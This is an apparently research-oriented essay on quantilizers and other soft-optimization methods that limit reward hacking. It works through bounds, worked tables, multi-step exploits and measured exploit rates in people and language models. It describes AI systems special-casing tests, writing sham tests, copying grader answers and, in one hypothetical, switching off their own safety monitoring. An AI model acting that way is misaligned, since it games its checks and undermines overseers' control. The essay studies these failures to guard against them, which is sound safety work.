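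Their positive result therefore applies only when the fraction of corrupt states is at most p. It also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can stay in a state for as long as it likes, and that high rewards are plentiful. Plentiful means that for every x between 0 and 1, at most a fraction x of the states have a true reward below x. So at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that agents outside toy problems seldom have this much control over where they stay. They think some weaker version of the assumption about rewards may often hold, because there are usually many ways to get a reward.

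The agent first wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random from all those with an observed reward of at least t, goes there and stays. At least a fraction 1 − t of all states should clear the threshold. In the worst case every corrupt state clears it too and is really worth nothing. The agent then ends up in a corrupt state with probability at most p/(1 − t), and otherwise earns at least t per step, so:

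regret ≤ 1 − t × (1 − p/(1 − t))

The fraction 1 − t has the role of q, and p has the role of ε, so p/(1 − t) is the same ratio as ε/q. What the theorem adds is a price for selecting too little. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives (1 − t) + p/(1 − t) − p. The first term is the loss from accepting mediocre states, and the second is the loss from corrupt ones. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at 1 − t = √p. The bound is then:

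regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √p)²

| Corrupt fraction p | Best threshold t | Highest chance of a corrupt state | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | 6% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 32% | 53% |

The limit on regret depends on the square root of the fraction of states that are corrupt, so the guarantee weakens quickly as that fraction rises from zero. To keep the limit below 10%, no more than about 0.26% of the states can be corrupt.

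For a fixed threshold, the bound becomes vacuous once there are at least as many corrupt states as states that clear the threshold, because every state the agent selects from could then be corrupt. This is the same collapse that occurs at q = ε. For example, if exactly a tenth of the states clear a threshold of 0.9, the bound is vacuous once a tenth of all states are corrupt. Lowering the threshold as p rises avoids a complete collapse until every state is corrupt, but the guarantee stops being useful long before that. The assumption about plentiful rewards implies that the average state is worth at least 0.5, so an agent that picked states at random would have a regret of at most 50%. The theorem's regret bound exceeds 50% once p exceeds about 8.6%. The agent may do better than the bound, since the proof uses only t as the value of every honest state above the threshold.

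Quantilizing improves greatly on maximizing when corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that maximizes observed reward can suffer nearly the highest possible regret even if only two states are corrupt. With 1,000 states at risk, its regret can reach 99.9%, while the quantilizing agent's regret is at most about 9%. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true rewards can do equally badly. If it cannot check which states are corrupt, it tends to settle on the most promising observed reward, which may be false.

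Everitt and colleagues conclude that whether quantilizing succeeds depends on how many corrupt solutions there are relative to good ones. In their boat-racing example, circling for points scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so they expect that a quantilizing agent could give up roughly 20% of its observed reward and choose from a large range of winning strategies. They also suggest that tampering with one's own reward sensor may be rare among possible strategies, since it may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. Both examples favour quantilizing because honest strategies are plentiful. Special-casing a test takes a few lines of code, so there is less reason to expect it to be rare.

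The exploit rate also depends on whether the base distribution is uniform over actions or over states, even if the environment stays the same. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice between an honest state, which only one action leads to, and a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward, which all the other actions lead to. Suppose there are 100 actions. If the base distribution gives each action the same probability, the exploit rate is 99%, and no value of q gives a useful guarantee. If it gives each state the same probability instead, the agent has an even chance of landing in the honest one.

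For this reason, when Everitt and colleagues extended their agent to harder environments, they did not sample from all high-scoring strategies, many of which might get their reward from the same corrupt state. Their general version groups strategies by the states that supply their reward, with no overlap between groups, and picks a strategy with a probability proportional to the number of states in its group. The bound on regret has the same form as before and no longer requires that the agent can stay in a state of its choice. But an agent that has to travel between rewarding states spends only a small part of its time in each, which usually forces the threshold close to 0. At a threshold of 0.1, the bound allows a regret of 90% even if no state is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues offer this version for theoretical purposes only, since it would have to evaluate every possible strategy before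 choosing one.

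## How does the share of exploits change as q shrinks?

The limit of ε/q is exact only if every exploit ranks above the cut-off. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the actual share for any ranking:

exploit share = ε × P(top q | exploit) / q

Here P(top q | exploit) is the probability that an exploit scores in the top fraction q. Suppose 10 of the coding system's 1,000 attempts special-case the tests, and 6 of those reach the top 100. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks an exploit 6% of the time, which matches 0.01 × 0.6/0.1.

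If exploits are as likely as other outputs to reach any given score, a fraction q of them lands in the top fraction q. Their share of the selected outputs is then εq/q = ε, however small q is. The coding system would behave this way if it ranked programs by something unrelated to special-casing, such as how neatly they are laid out.

If exploits score worse than the best honest programs, a small enough q removes them. Suppose the special-cased programs pass only two of the three tests, while 5% of attempts work and pass all three, and another 20% pass two honestly. At q = 0.26, the exploit share is 3.8%, because the slice contains every exploit but leaves out most of the bad programs. The share is 2.4% at q = 0.1 and zero at q = 0.05. It can therefore rise above ε and then fall as q shrinks.

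If exploits score better than honest work, their share rises towards its upper limit of ε/q as q shrinks. The share stays close to that limit only while nearly all the exploits score above the cut-off.

In each case only the ranking matters. Wahi gives the example of a score that overrates every action by the same amount. Selecting on it does no harm because the actions are still in the right order. A much smaller error can do a lot of damage if it affects only the exploits.

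### An example with normal scores

Suppose the scores of honest work and exploits are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with mean 0 for honest work and mean 2 for exploits. The exploit rate is 1%. An average exploit then outscores about 98% of honest work, but the best honest work still beats most exploits.

To find the exploit share, we first find the cut-off score that a fraction q of the base distribution exceeds. For q = 0.1, it is 1.32. About 9.3% of honest work and 75% of exploits score above it. Since honest work makes up 99% of the base distribution and exploits 1%, these are 9.25% and 0.75% of the whole distribution, which add up to 10%. The exploit share is therefore 0.75/10, or 7.5%.

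| q | Exploits above the cut-off | Exploit share | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 32% | 32% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 7.3% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9% | 93% | 100% |

The limit on the share of exploits is nearly exact at q = 0.5. At q = 0.01 it allows a share of 100%, but the true share is only 32%, so most of the quantilizer's actions are still not exploits. The share keeps rising as q shrinks further, because each extra point of score multiplies the odds that an action is an exploit by about 7.4. Above a score of 3.3, an action is more likely to be an exploit than not.

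Exploits can dominate the highest scores even when they score lower than honest work on average, so an operator who compares only the averages can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose we count failed attempts at gaming the tests as well as successful ones. Because many fail, these attempts average 1 point below honest work, but their scores have twice the spread. They make up about 0.6% of the top half and 1.3% of the top tenth, so moderate selection seems harmless. Their share then rises to 4.7% at q = 0.01, 19% at q = 0.001 and 65% at q = 0.0001, because the few attempts that succeed score very high.

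Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out in *Whether or Where?* which group dominates at extreme scores. They study best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, but their limits for very large n also apply to a quantilizer with very small q, since both select from the very top of the ranking. In their basic model, an action's score is its true value plus a random error, and true value has a maximum.

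The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A normal error of 5 standard deviations is 90 times less likely than one of 4, so a very high score is much more likely if the action is good, and average true value keeps rising with selection. Extreme errors are relatively common when the distribution has heavy tails. For example, under Student's t with three degrees of freedom, an error of 100 is only about 4% less likely than an error of 99. A score of 100 is then almost no evidence of whether the action is worth 0 or 1, and the average true value at the top falls back to that of the base distribution. With Laplace errors, which lie in between, the average true value plateaus.

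These results assume that errors have the same distribution for good and bad actions. Gui and colleagues show that without this assumption, even normally distributed errors can make heavy selection worse than a random draw if the errors are largest for the worst actions. An action with an extreme score is most likely to come from the group with the heaviest tail. If the tails are equally heavy, it is most likely to come from the group with the widest spread, and the group's true value matters only if the spreads are also equal.

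### Which q gives the most true value?

The operator wants good work as well as a low share of exploits, and imitation would usually keep the share low but produce mediocre work. Suppose honest work in the normal example is worth exactly its score, and exploits are worth either 0 or −5.

The average score of the top fraction q of a standard normal distribution is φ(z)/q, where z is the cut-off and φ is the height of the normal curve, as *OptiSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, derives. This gives 0.80 at q = 0.5, 2.67 at q = 0.01 and 3.96 at q = 0.0001, which is what the quantilizer would achieve if there were no exploits. With 1% exploits the figures are:

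| q | Average score | True value if exploits are worth 0 | True value if exploits are worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| 0.08 | 1.95 | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| 0.02 | 2.59 | 1.96 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 2.89 | 1.89 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 3.85 | 1.01 | −2.63 |
| 0.0001 | 4.68 | 0.30 | −4.36 |

The average score rises all the way down the table. True value peaks near q = 0.02 if exploits are worthless, and near q = 0.08 if each one does 5 points of damage. In the second case, true value barely changes between q = 0.1 and q = 0.07, but it falls steeply as q shrinks further. By q = 0.005 it averages about −0.5, ten times as bad as imitation.

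Lowering q discards the lowest-scoring actions in the slice, which raises the average value only if those actions are worth less than the ones that remain. The average therefore peaks where the two are worth the same. At q = 0.02, the actions at the cut-off score 2.15, but about 9% of them are exploits. If exploits are worth 0, the actions at the cut-off are worth 1.95 on average, almost exactly the average for the whole slice, so lowering q further would not raise it. If exploits are harmful, the average value of actions starts to fall at a lower score, so the peak comes at a larger q.

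To find the peak this way, an operator would need to know the score distributions of exploits and honest work. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes deriving q from an upper limit on the score's average error, which is easier to measure. The designer sets this limit by testing the score on examples held back from training.

In the example with worthless exploits, exploits make up 1% of actions and their scores are about 2 points too high, so the average error k is about 0.02. Taylor's guarantee, the expected score minus k/q, is highest at q ≈ 0.045, where the operator is guaranteed at least 1.78 and actually gets about 1.87. This is close to the best possible value, 1.96, and the operator can achieve it without knowing which actions have the wrong scores.

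The method is less attractive if the bound on the error is loose. Gillen mentions a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a model that classifies handwritten digits, when the true error was probably about 1.8%. If our operator overestimated k by the same factor of nine, they would choose q ≈ 0.28 and get a true value of only about 1.18. Underestimating k leads the operator to choose a smaller q, which can fall below the point where the true value peaks.

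An operator who can check some outputs for correctness has a more direct test. Gui and colleagues compare the average true value of the highest-scoring outputs with that of all outputs. They use the difference as a warning sign for best-of-n sampling, and it also equals what a quantilizer would gain over imitation. They tested 13 reward models (models trained to score answers) on five kinds of task. Each prompt had 32 answers, and the comparison used the top four.

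In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, a quantilizer with q = 0.125 would have been correct less often than sampling from the full set of answers at random. All six were programming tasks. The wrong programs weren't necessarily exploits, since a reward model can give a high score to a program that is merely faulty, but selecting by score still increased their share. I think the other 59 results are reassuring only for values of q near an eighth. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 0.1% of the base distribution once in a hundred choices, so the results of a test at q = 0.1 would barely change even if everything in that top 0.1% were an exploit.

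### Four shapes of score against cost

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, used sketches to describe the same trade-off in a post dated June 2017 in the *Mild Optimization* index on LessWrong, an online forum. He plots each action's proxy score against its cost, with cost on a logarithmic scale.

A quantilizer is well suited to a base distribution with three groups of actions. Most actions have ordinary scores and low costs. A smaller share have high scores and low costs. A very small share have the highest scores and enormous costs, and a maximizer would choose from these. A quantilizer with a suitable q draws mostly from the second group.

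Armstrong's other sketches show how this can fail. If q is too large, the slice fills up with mediocre actions. In the normal example, q = 0.5 gives an average true value below 0.8, although more than twice that is available. If q is too small, only the costly actions remain, as at q = 0.0001. Sometimes no value of q works, because the only way to score highly is to do something costly. Armstrong says that in this last case the designers have chosen a terrible score. I think that is right, and no method of selecting on the score would fix it. For example, if every program that passed the tests had special-cased them, the operator would need different tests.

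The first two failures require opposite corrections, and the operator can't tell from the score alone which one is happening. The average score is respectable at q = 0.5 and excellent at q = 0.0001. Armstrong suggests studying how actions are distributed by score, but acknowledges that nobody can calculate the cost directly.

He also considers a design that accepts any action whose score is within a set percentage of the best available. This is less likely to let in mediocre actions but more likely to leave only harmful ones. Suppose the best score in a large batch from the normal example is 4.35. Accepting everything within 10% of it means accepting scores above about 3.9. Only 3 actions in 10,000 score that high, and about 86% of them are exploits.

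The design looks much better if the score has a maximum that honest work can reach. Armstrong imagines a system that has to make one paperclip and gets no extra credit for a second. The designers leave simple machinery within its reach, so they know of at least one safe way to do the job. Many similar ways are then probably also safe and score close to the maximum.

A maximum score can stop the exploit share from rising as q shrinks. In the earlier example of the coding system with three tests, working and special-cased programs tie for full marks. If the system breaks ties at random, the exploit share is one in six at q = 0.06 and stays there for any smaller q, because a special-cased program cannot score higher than a working one. Breaking ties by running time removes this protection because it favours special-cased programs.

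### Would it help to discard the top of the ranking too?

If the worst exploits have the highest scores, it seems natural to discard the highest-scoring actions too. In May 2023, Alex Altair asked on LessWrong why a quantilizer shouldn't sample between, for example, the 90th and 99th percentiles instead of from the whole top tenth.

Under Taylor's assumptions, discarding the highest-scoring actions makes the guarantee worse. An adversary who decides where the errors go has no reason to put them among the discarded actions. The agent now samples from 9% of the base distribution instead of 10%, so the highest amplification factor rises from 10 to 11.1. With ε = 1%, the limit on the exploit share rises from 10% to 11.1%. Discarding the highest-scoring actions also lowers the expected score.

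Discarding the top can still help if we know something about where the errors are. Here is the effect in the normal example:

| Sampling range | Exploit share | True value if exploits are worth 0 | True value if exploits are worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole top 10% | 7.5% | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| Top 10% without the top 1% | 4.8% | 1.63 | 1.39 |

The cut removes a good part of the exploits in both cases, but it improves true value only if exploits are harmful. When exploits are merely worthless, the top 1% averages 1.89 in true value, more than the rest of the slice, even though nearly a third of it is exploits. With harmful exploits, the trimmed range does better than any ordinary quantilizer in this example.

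Gillen gives a more general condition, in which the agent has a range of plausible true values for each action. The designer knows that the true values of ordinary actions usually fall where the agent considers them likely. If the range is very wide for some actions, their true values could be far below the agent's estimates without contradicting what the designer knows, so an agent that prepares for the worst should avoid them. If those actions have the highest scores, the best policy discards the top of the ranking.

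So the proposal depends on the score becoming less reliable towards the top, by enough to outweigh the higher scores there. *AISC team report* (Fischer and colleagues, 2023), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, simulates a case where this holds. The errors in the score are normally distributed, but their spread varies at random from one action to the next. Actions with moderately high scores are then the best on average. The very highest scores belong mostly to actions with unusually large errors, and the expected true value of these actions falls back towards the average for all actions.

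Fischer and colleagues also built a case where discarding the top-scoring actions would miss much of the problem. Errors there cluster around −1, 0 and 1. If true values range from −0.5 to 0.5, as in their other simulation, an action that scores 0.4 is usually worth 0.4, but one that scores 0.6 is usually worth −0.4 and overrated by 1. Expected true value therefore rises and falls several times as the score increases, and some of the low stretches are in the middle of the score range.

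Removing the top 1% of the ranking may not lower the share of exploits in the rest of the top tenth. If exploits make up ε = 1% of the base distribution and all fall in the top tenth, they make up 10% of that tenth. If they are spread evenly through it, their share stays at 10% after the cut, and the operator loses the best-scoring honest work without any safety benefit. If they all lie between the 90th and 99th percentiles, the cut removes only honest work, and the exploit share rises to 11.1%.

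Someone who knew how the errors were distributed would have no reason to sample from a range of scores. In the normal example with worthless exploits, the best policy is to always choose an action with a score of about 2.6, which has an expected true value of 2.08, compared with 1.96 for the best quantilizer. But this policy depends entirely on the assumed distribution. If the exploits instead clustered around 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about three in four of the policy's choices would be exploits. A 0.02-quantilizer would still pick an exploit half the time, though that is within its bound.

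AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* calls the cut a good idea in practice, but one that nobody can prove safe without extra assumptions about the score or the actions. I am less confident that it would usually help, because small scoring details can change the answer. If working and special-cased programs tie for full marks and the system orders them randomly, discarding the top 1% of attempts removes both kinds in proportion, and one submission in six is still an exploit at q = 0.06. If the system breaks ties by running time, the same cut removes every special-cased program and leaves only working ones.

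## What happens when the system chooses many times?

The proof of the 1/q bound covers a single choice, but that choice can be any size. The coding system could treat a complete program as one action, quantilize each line separately, or treat a year of work as one long plan. The unit of choice affects the exploit rate as well as the bound. If 1% of ordinary attempts special-case the tests, a batch of 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of containing at least one exploit.

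### Whole plans and separate steps

Suppose a plan has T steps. A system that quantilizes the whole plan ranks complete plans by total score and treats each one as a single action, so the 1/q bound applies for any T.

A system that quantilizes each step separately can make the first step up to 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, then do the same to the second step given the first, and so on. A plan's probability is the product of its step probabilities, so over T steps it can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)^T. With q = 0.1 and six steps, the limit is a factor of one million, compared with 10 if the system quantilizes the whole plan once.

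Taylor illustrates the difference with two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is one-eighth. If the system quantilizes the pair, it draws from the eighth of all pairs with the highest totals, those that add up to at least 1.5. If it quantilizes each game separately, it draws each number from between 0.875 and 1.

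Now suppose all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. The base distribution picks such a pair one time in 64. The system that quantilizes the pair does so one time in 8, so its expected harm is 8 times that of the base distribution. The system that quantilizes the games separately picks such a pair every time, so its expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution.

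Quantilizing the games separately also raises the average total score from 1.667 to 1.875, but only because the selection is much stronger. Quantilizing the pair at q = 1/64 would give the same limit of 64 and a slightly higher average of 1.882. An operator who has to quantilize the games separately can still keep the limit for the pair at 8 by raising q to about 35% in each game. The average total is then 1.646, just below the 1.667 from quantilizing the pair.

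The same correction works for longer plans, but the system can soon do very little selection at each step. To keep the limit for the whole plan at 10, it must keep the top 79% of options at each step of a ten-step plan, and the top 97.7% at each step of a hundred-step plan. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a system discarded only the lowest-ranked tenth of the options at each of 500 tokens, some texts could become about 10²³ times as likely as before, and the bound would be useless for almost any exploit.

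The coding system can easily quantilize whole programs because it tests them all before submitting one. This is harder when the system can't undo a step, such as sending an email. It then has to choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and rank policies by their predicted results. In his multi-step games, Carey likewise defines an action as a whole policy and scores it over a complete episode. Everitt and colleagues' agent also avoids repeated multiplication, since it picks one high-scoring strategy at random and keeps to it.

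Quantilizing whole plans limits what a system can achieve. Suppose a ten-step project succeeds only if every step is among the best tenth of what people would do. People acting as usual would succeed one time in 10 billion, so a 0.1-quantilizer choosing among whole plans succeeds at most one time in a billion. A system that quantilized each step could succeed every time. The limit that keeps long exploits rare also keeps long runs of unusually good work rare, because it applies equally to good and harmful plans.

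### Exploits that take several steps

Suppose the coding system also writes its own tests, and that cheating takes three steps. First, it writes tests that all have the same correct answer, such as "yes". Next, it reviews the tests and adds no harder ones. Finally, it submits a program that always prints "yes". If each step has a 10% probability under the base distribution, given the steps before it, the full exploit has a probability of 0.1%.

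| q | Limit if the system quantilizes the whole plan | Limit if it quantilizes each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 100% |

Halving q doubles the limit for the whole plan but multiplies the limit for separate steps by eight. In the worst case at q = 0.1, each step of the exploit exactly fills the top tenth of its own ranking, so the system cheats on every task. For a system that quantilizes steps, the relevant rate is the 1 in 10 at each step. An operator who measured only complete attempts would find that 1 in 1,000 were exploits and might think q = 0.1 safe.

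Longer exploits can be even rarer in ordinary behaviour and just as easy to reach for a quantilizer applied at every step. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that received an unearned bonus of 50 points for staying in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. They expected random movement to trigger the bonus only rarely. If random movement kept the arm in the region half the time at each frame, it would complete the sequence about once in 33,000 tries from a given start, while a 0.5-quantilizer applied at every frame could complete it every time.

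This happens only if each step ranks highly before the exploit has succeeded. Easy tests have no particular merit on their own, so they rank first only if the system scores a step by how many tests it expects to pass at the end.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies almost the same exploit in reinforcement learning. It defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy with a high total reward in which at least two steps are jointly necessary but individually insufficient. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. Ordinary training, which rewards early steps for what they make possible later, taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct output. The model earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate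 set of good tests.

Their alternative trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. The overseer must not base this judgement on what actually happened afterwards. A model trained this way earned less of the measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. When the researchers let the judgement depend on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return.

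Farquhar and colleagues changed how a model learns and did not test a quantilizer, but the same change to the scores would help one. Suppose the coding system ranks tests only by whether they are correct, and easy tests are no more likely to be correct than hard ones. The first two steps of the exploit then stay at 10% each, but the third can still rise to 100%, because by that point a program that prints "yes" passes every test. The complete exploit happens 1% of the time, which equals the limit for the whole plan.

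This protection does not stop exploits that need only one step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. It also makes the system give up good strategies whose early steps look pointless to the overseer.

### Single-step exploits over many tasks

Special-casing takes one step, so a system that does many separate tasks faces it afresh each time. If the exploit rate is ε on every task, the limit of ε/q applies to each choice, and the expected number of exploits over T tasks is at most:

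Tε/q

With ε = 1% and q = 0.1, a quantilizer produces at most 100 exploits on average over 1,000 tasks, compared with 10 under the base distribution. This limit grows with the number of tasks, but it stays at 10 times the base distribution's average.

The same expression limits the chance of at least one exploit, which matters most when a single exploit would be a disaster. For an exploit with a base rate of one in a million, the limit at q = 0.1 is 1% over 1,000 tasks. Over 100,000 tasks it reaches 100%, although sampling from the base distribution that many times would have only about a 10% chance of producing an exploit. A value of q that is safe for one choice may therefore be too small for a system that makes many.

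Taylor generalises this result to any total cost that is the sum of a separate cost for each action. The single-choice bound then applies to every term, so the total expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Taylor argues for this assumption largely from intuition, since quantilizing separate choices usually seems harmless, whereas the general limit of (1/q)^T would rule out almost any long run of them. According to MIRI, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games without such an assumption.

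The assumption can fail, as it does in the two number games. The harm there came only from naming two high numbers together, so it can't be split into separate harms for each game that add up correctly.

Taylor also gives a more extreme counterexample. An AI system trades a single share of Google every minute, and the base distribution buys or sells with equal probability. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million minutes, it runs the resulting file as a program, which launches a hostile AI if the system's orders happen to encode the source code for one.

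Each order in that sequence is only twice as likely as under the base distribution, so if costs added across orders, the system would be at most twice as costly as random trading. But the system produces the whole sequence of a million orders with certainty, while random trading would produce it with a probability of one in 2^1,000,000.

Taylor notes that a trader who quantilized each order independently would not do this, since one minute's trading profit is unrelated to the hidden program. But both traders would pass a test based on additive costs. Taylor leaves open whether some intermediate assumption could permit the ordinary trader and rule out the other.

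In ordinary software, for example, one change might give a test account administrator rights, and another, made weeks later, might print the account's password in the public documentation. Either change alone does little damage, but together they let strangers take over the system. Overlapping harms are less of a problem. If deleting the same records twice is no worse than deleting them once, adding up the harm from each deletion overstates the total damage, so the sum is still a valid upper limit.

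### When one choice changes the next

Even if costs add, the limit can fail when earlier choices change the situation for later ones. Suppose a system decides every hour whether its safety monitoring should be on. In any given hour, ordinary operators turn it off with 1% probability if it is on, and turn it back on with 10% probability if it is off. Over a long period, this leaves the monitoring off about 9% of the time.

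Now suppose the score is higher without monitoring, and a 0.5-quantilizer makes the decision each hour. While the monitoring is on, the quantilizer turns it off with a probability of 2%, twice the ordinary rate. Once it is off, operators ordinarily leave it off 90% of the time, so that option fills the whole top half and the quantilizer never turns it back on. The monitoring ends up off permanently, which is 11 times as much time off as under ordinary behaviour, although no option became more than twice as likely in any single decision. The formula Tε/q doesn't apply here because ε is 1% while the monitoring is on and 90% while it is off.

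*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) completes an extension of quantilizing to Markov decision processes, the standard model of linked choices. In this model, the system's current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. Kosoy attaches the hidden penalty to states instead of actions, so the total penalty depends on how much time the system spends in each state. Early periods may count for more than later ones.

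Write b(s) for the share of time that the base policy spends in state s, d(s) for the share under the new policy, and P(s) for the penalty, which is never negative. If M is the largest value of d(s)/b(s) for any state, then:

Σ d(s)P(s) ≤ M × Σ b(s)P(s)

This is the single-choice bound with states in place of actions and M in place of 1/q. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it has the highest guaranteed performance, which is its expected reward minus k × M, where k is the largest average penalty the base policy might incur. In the monitoring example, a policy with M = 2 leaves the monitoring off at most 18% of the time, however many hours it runs.

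The size of k determines how far the policy should depart from ordinary behaviour. Suppose an unmonitored hour earns $50 more than a monitored one. If all the hidden harm falls in unmonitored hours, each of those hours costs 11 times k in harm. The extra $50 exceeds that cost only if k is below about $4.55 an hour. Above that, the policy with the best guarantee leaves monitoring off as often as ordinary operators do.

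A quantilal policy usually can't be described as a draw from the top fraction of anything, because the system can't divide its time between states however it likes. It may have to pass through a state with little reward to reach one with more. Kosoy's algorithm therefore searches over the share of time the system spends taking each action in each state. These shares must add up to 1 and fit the way actions lead from state to state, and the system must never enter a state the base policy never visits. Every requirement is linear, and so is the guaranteed performance once it is written as one limit per state. Linear programming can then find the exact best policy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With the usual form of discounting, the policy needs to know only the current state, not the history, though it may have to choose actions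 at random.

Kosoy's result thus recovers a single multiplier for a whole run of linked choices. It also covers multi-step exploits if some state records that the exploit happened. If the coding system's states include "sham tests in place and a sham program submitted", and ordinary attempts end there 0.1% of the time, a policy with M = 10 ends there at most 1% of the time, however many steps the cheating took.

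The guarantee assumes that harm adds up over the states visited, so a harmful pattern counts only if a state represents it. In the stock-trading example, the state would have to include every order so far. The guarantee could then cover the hidden program, but a million binary orders can produce 2^1,000,000 different histories, so even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would be impractical. The operator must also know how each action changes the state and how often ordinary behaviour visits each state, including the rare ones that exploits lead to.

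Laidlaw and colleagues found experimental evidence for limiting changes in how often a policy visits each state instead of changes in its individual actions, although they limit average divergence and not the largest ratio. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the score mainly rewarded reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy led to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range, because the small differences accumulated. They also prove that, in general, almost no limit on the divergence between action probabilities can guarantee a minimum change in true reward.

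Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with each kind of limit and compared the best settings. In the diabetes simulation, the base policy got a true reward of about −73,000, and the best policy with a limit on actions got about the same. The best policy with a limit on visits to states and the actions taken there got about −48,000, not far from the −43,000 of a policy trained on the true reward. Limits on state visits also did better than limits on actions in the other three multi-step environments. The two kinds of limit are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but the researchers expected them to differ once developers trained language models to hold long conversations and use tools, as many now do.

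Staying close to the base policy's states can still rule out improvements along with exploits, since a better way of working may lead to states that people seldom reach. Opryshko and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by judging new experience instead of limiting distance. Their system trains one temporary copy of itself with a new piece of experience and another without it, and keeps the experience only if the first copy scores at least as well as the second on the system's current estimate of reward. In seven simulated tasks, including the robot arm, it performed about as well as a system trained on the true reward. But it has to learn that estimate from a starting set of experience that contains no exploits. For the robot arm, experience from random movement was sufficiently free of them. In the simpler grid-based tasks, random exploration soon found the exploits, so the researchers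 had to build separate versions of the environment with the exploits removed.

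## How often do people and pretrained models use exploits, and can the rate be measured?

The coding system's 1% exploit rate was an assumption. Measured rates range from well under 1% to more than 80%, depending on the task, what the person or model has just seen, and what the researchers count as an exploit.

### People in cheating experiments

Psychologists measure dishonesty with tasks in which people can lie without anyone seeing. In *General Belief in a Just World Is Positively Associated with Dishonest Behavior*, about 500 participants reported their own results in a coin-toss game. Chance would give 50% wins, but 63.3% of participants reported a win. If nobody who won reported a loss, 13.3% of the reports were lies. The same calculation gives 26.7% for an earlier online sample, in which 76.7% reported a win. In *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, about 100 people said they had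 tossed a coin to decide who would get the shorter of two tasks. 68.3% of them got the shorter task, so about 18.3% had cheated.

If ε = 13.3%, even plain imitation exceeds a 5% limit on the exploit share, and at q = 0.1 the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. But the exploit rate can be calculated directly from these data, because all the reported wins tie for the top score and 21% of them are lies. A quantilizer that breaks ties at random would therefore pick a lie 21% of the time at any q up to 0.63.

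People also tend to cheat less than they could. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* contrasts this with the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which a rational person who gains from cheating does it as much as possible. In *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, participants could claim up to 50 cents, and honest reports would have earned 25 cents on average. They claimed about 29 cents when reporting ten coin tosses, equivalent to misreporting 8% of the tosses, and about 34.5 cents when reporting a die roll.

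Asking people how often others cheat would have given a poor estimate. Participants in the die study expected their peers to claim about 43.5 cents, which implies a dishonest gain roughly twice the actual one.

All of these lies were about small private games. The rates may not carry over to, say, engineers whose colleagues read their code, and they don't measure how often people would consider a really dangerous plan.

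### Models before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward, including exploits, so a model's base distribution is different after it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that share the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Both worked on tasks, such as searching server logs, that they could solve honestly or with shortcuts, such as copying the answers from a file meant for the grader. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models differ in all of their training after pretraining, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

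For V3, a 5% limit on the exploit share requires q to be at least 0.12. This minimum is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for V3's exploit rate runs from 0.1% to 2.6%, and at 2.6% the minimum would be 0.52.

Khalifa and colleagues also measured special-casing on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Before any training on the researchers' puzzles, two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models used exploits in 3% to 4% of their programs that passed the visible tests. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the puzzles, the figures were 38% and 41%.

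These percentages count only programs that passed the visible tests, so they are higher than ε. If 80% of attempts passed, a figure of 4% would mean ε = 3.2%, and the bound at q = 0.1 would be 32%.

A model's exploit rate can differ greatly between sets of tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested a model trained on a set of assigned rules of conduct. Before reinforcement learning, the model exploited the tests in 0.5% of attempts at coding problems from ImpossibleBench, but its exploit rate was 23% on School of Reward Hacks, a set of low-stakes tasks that are easy to game.

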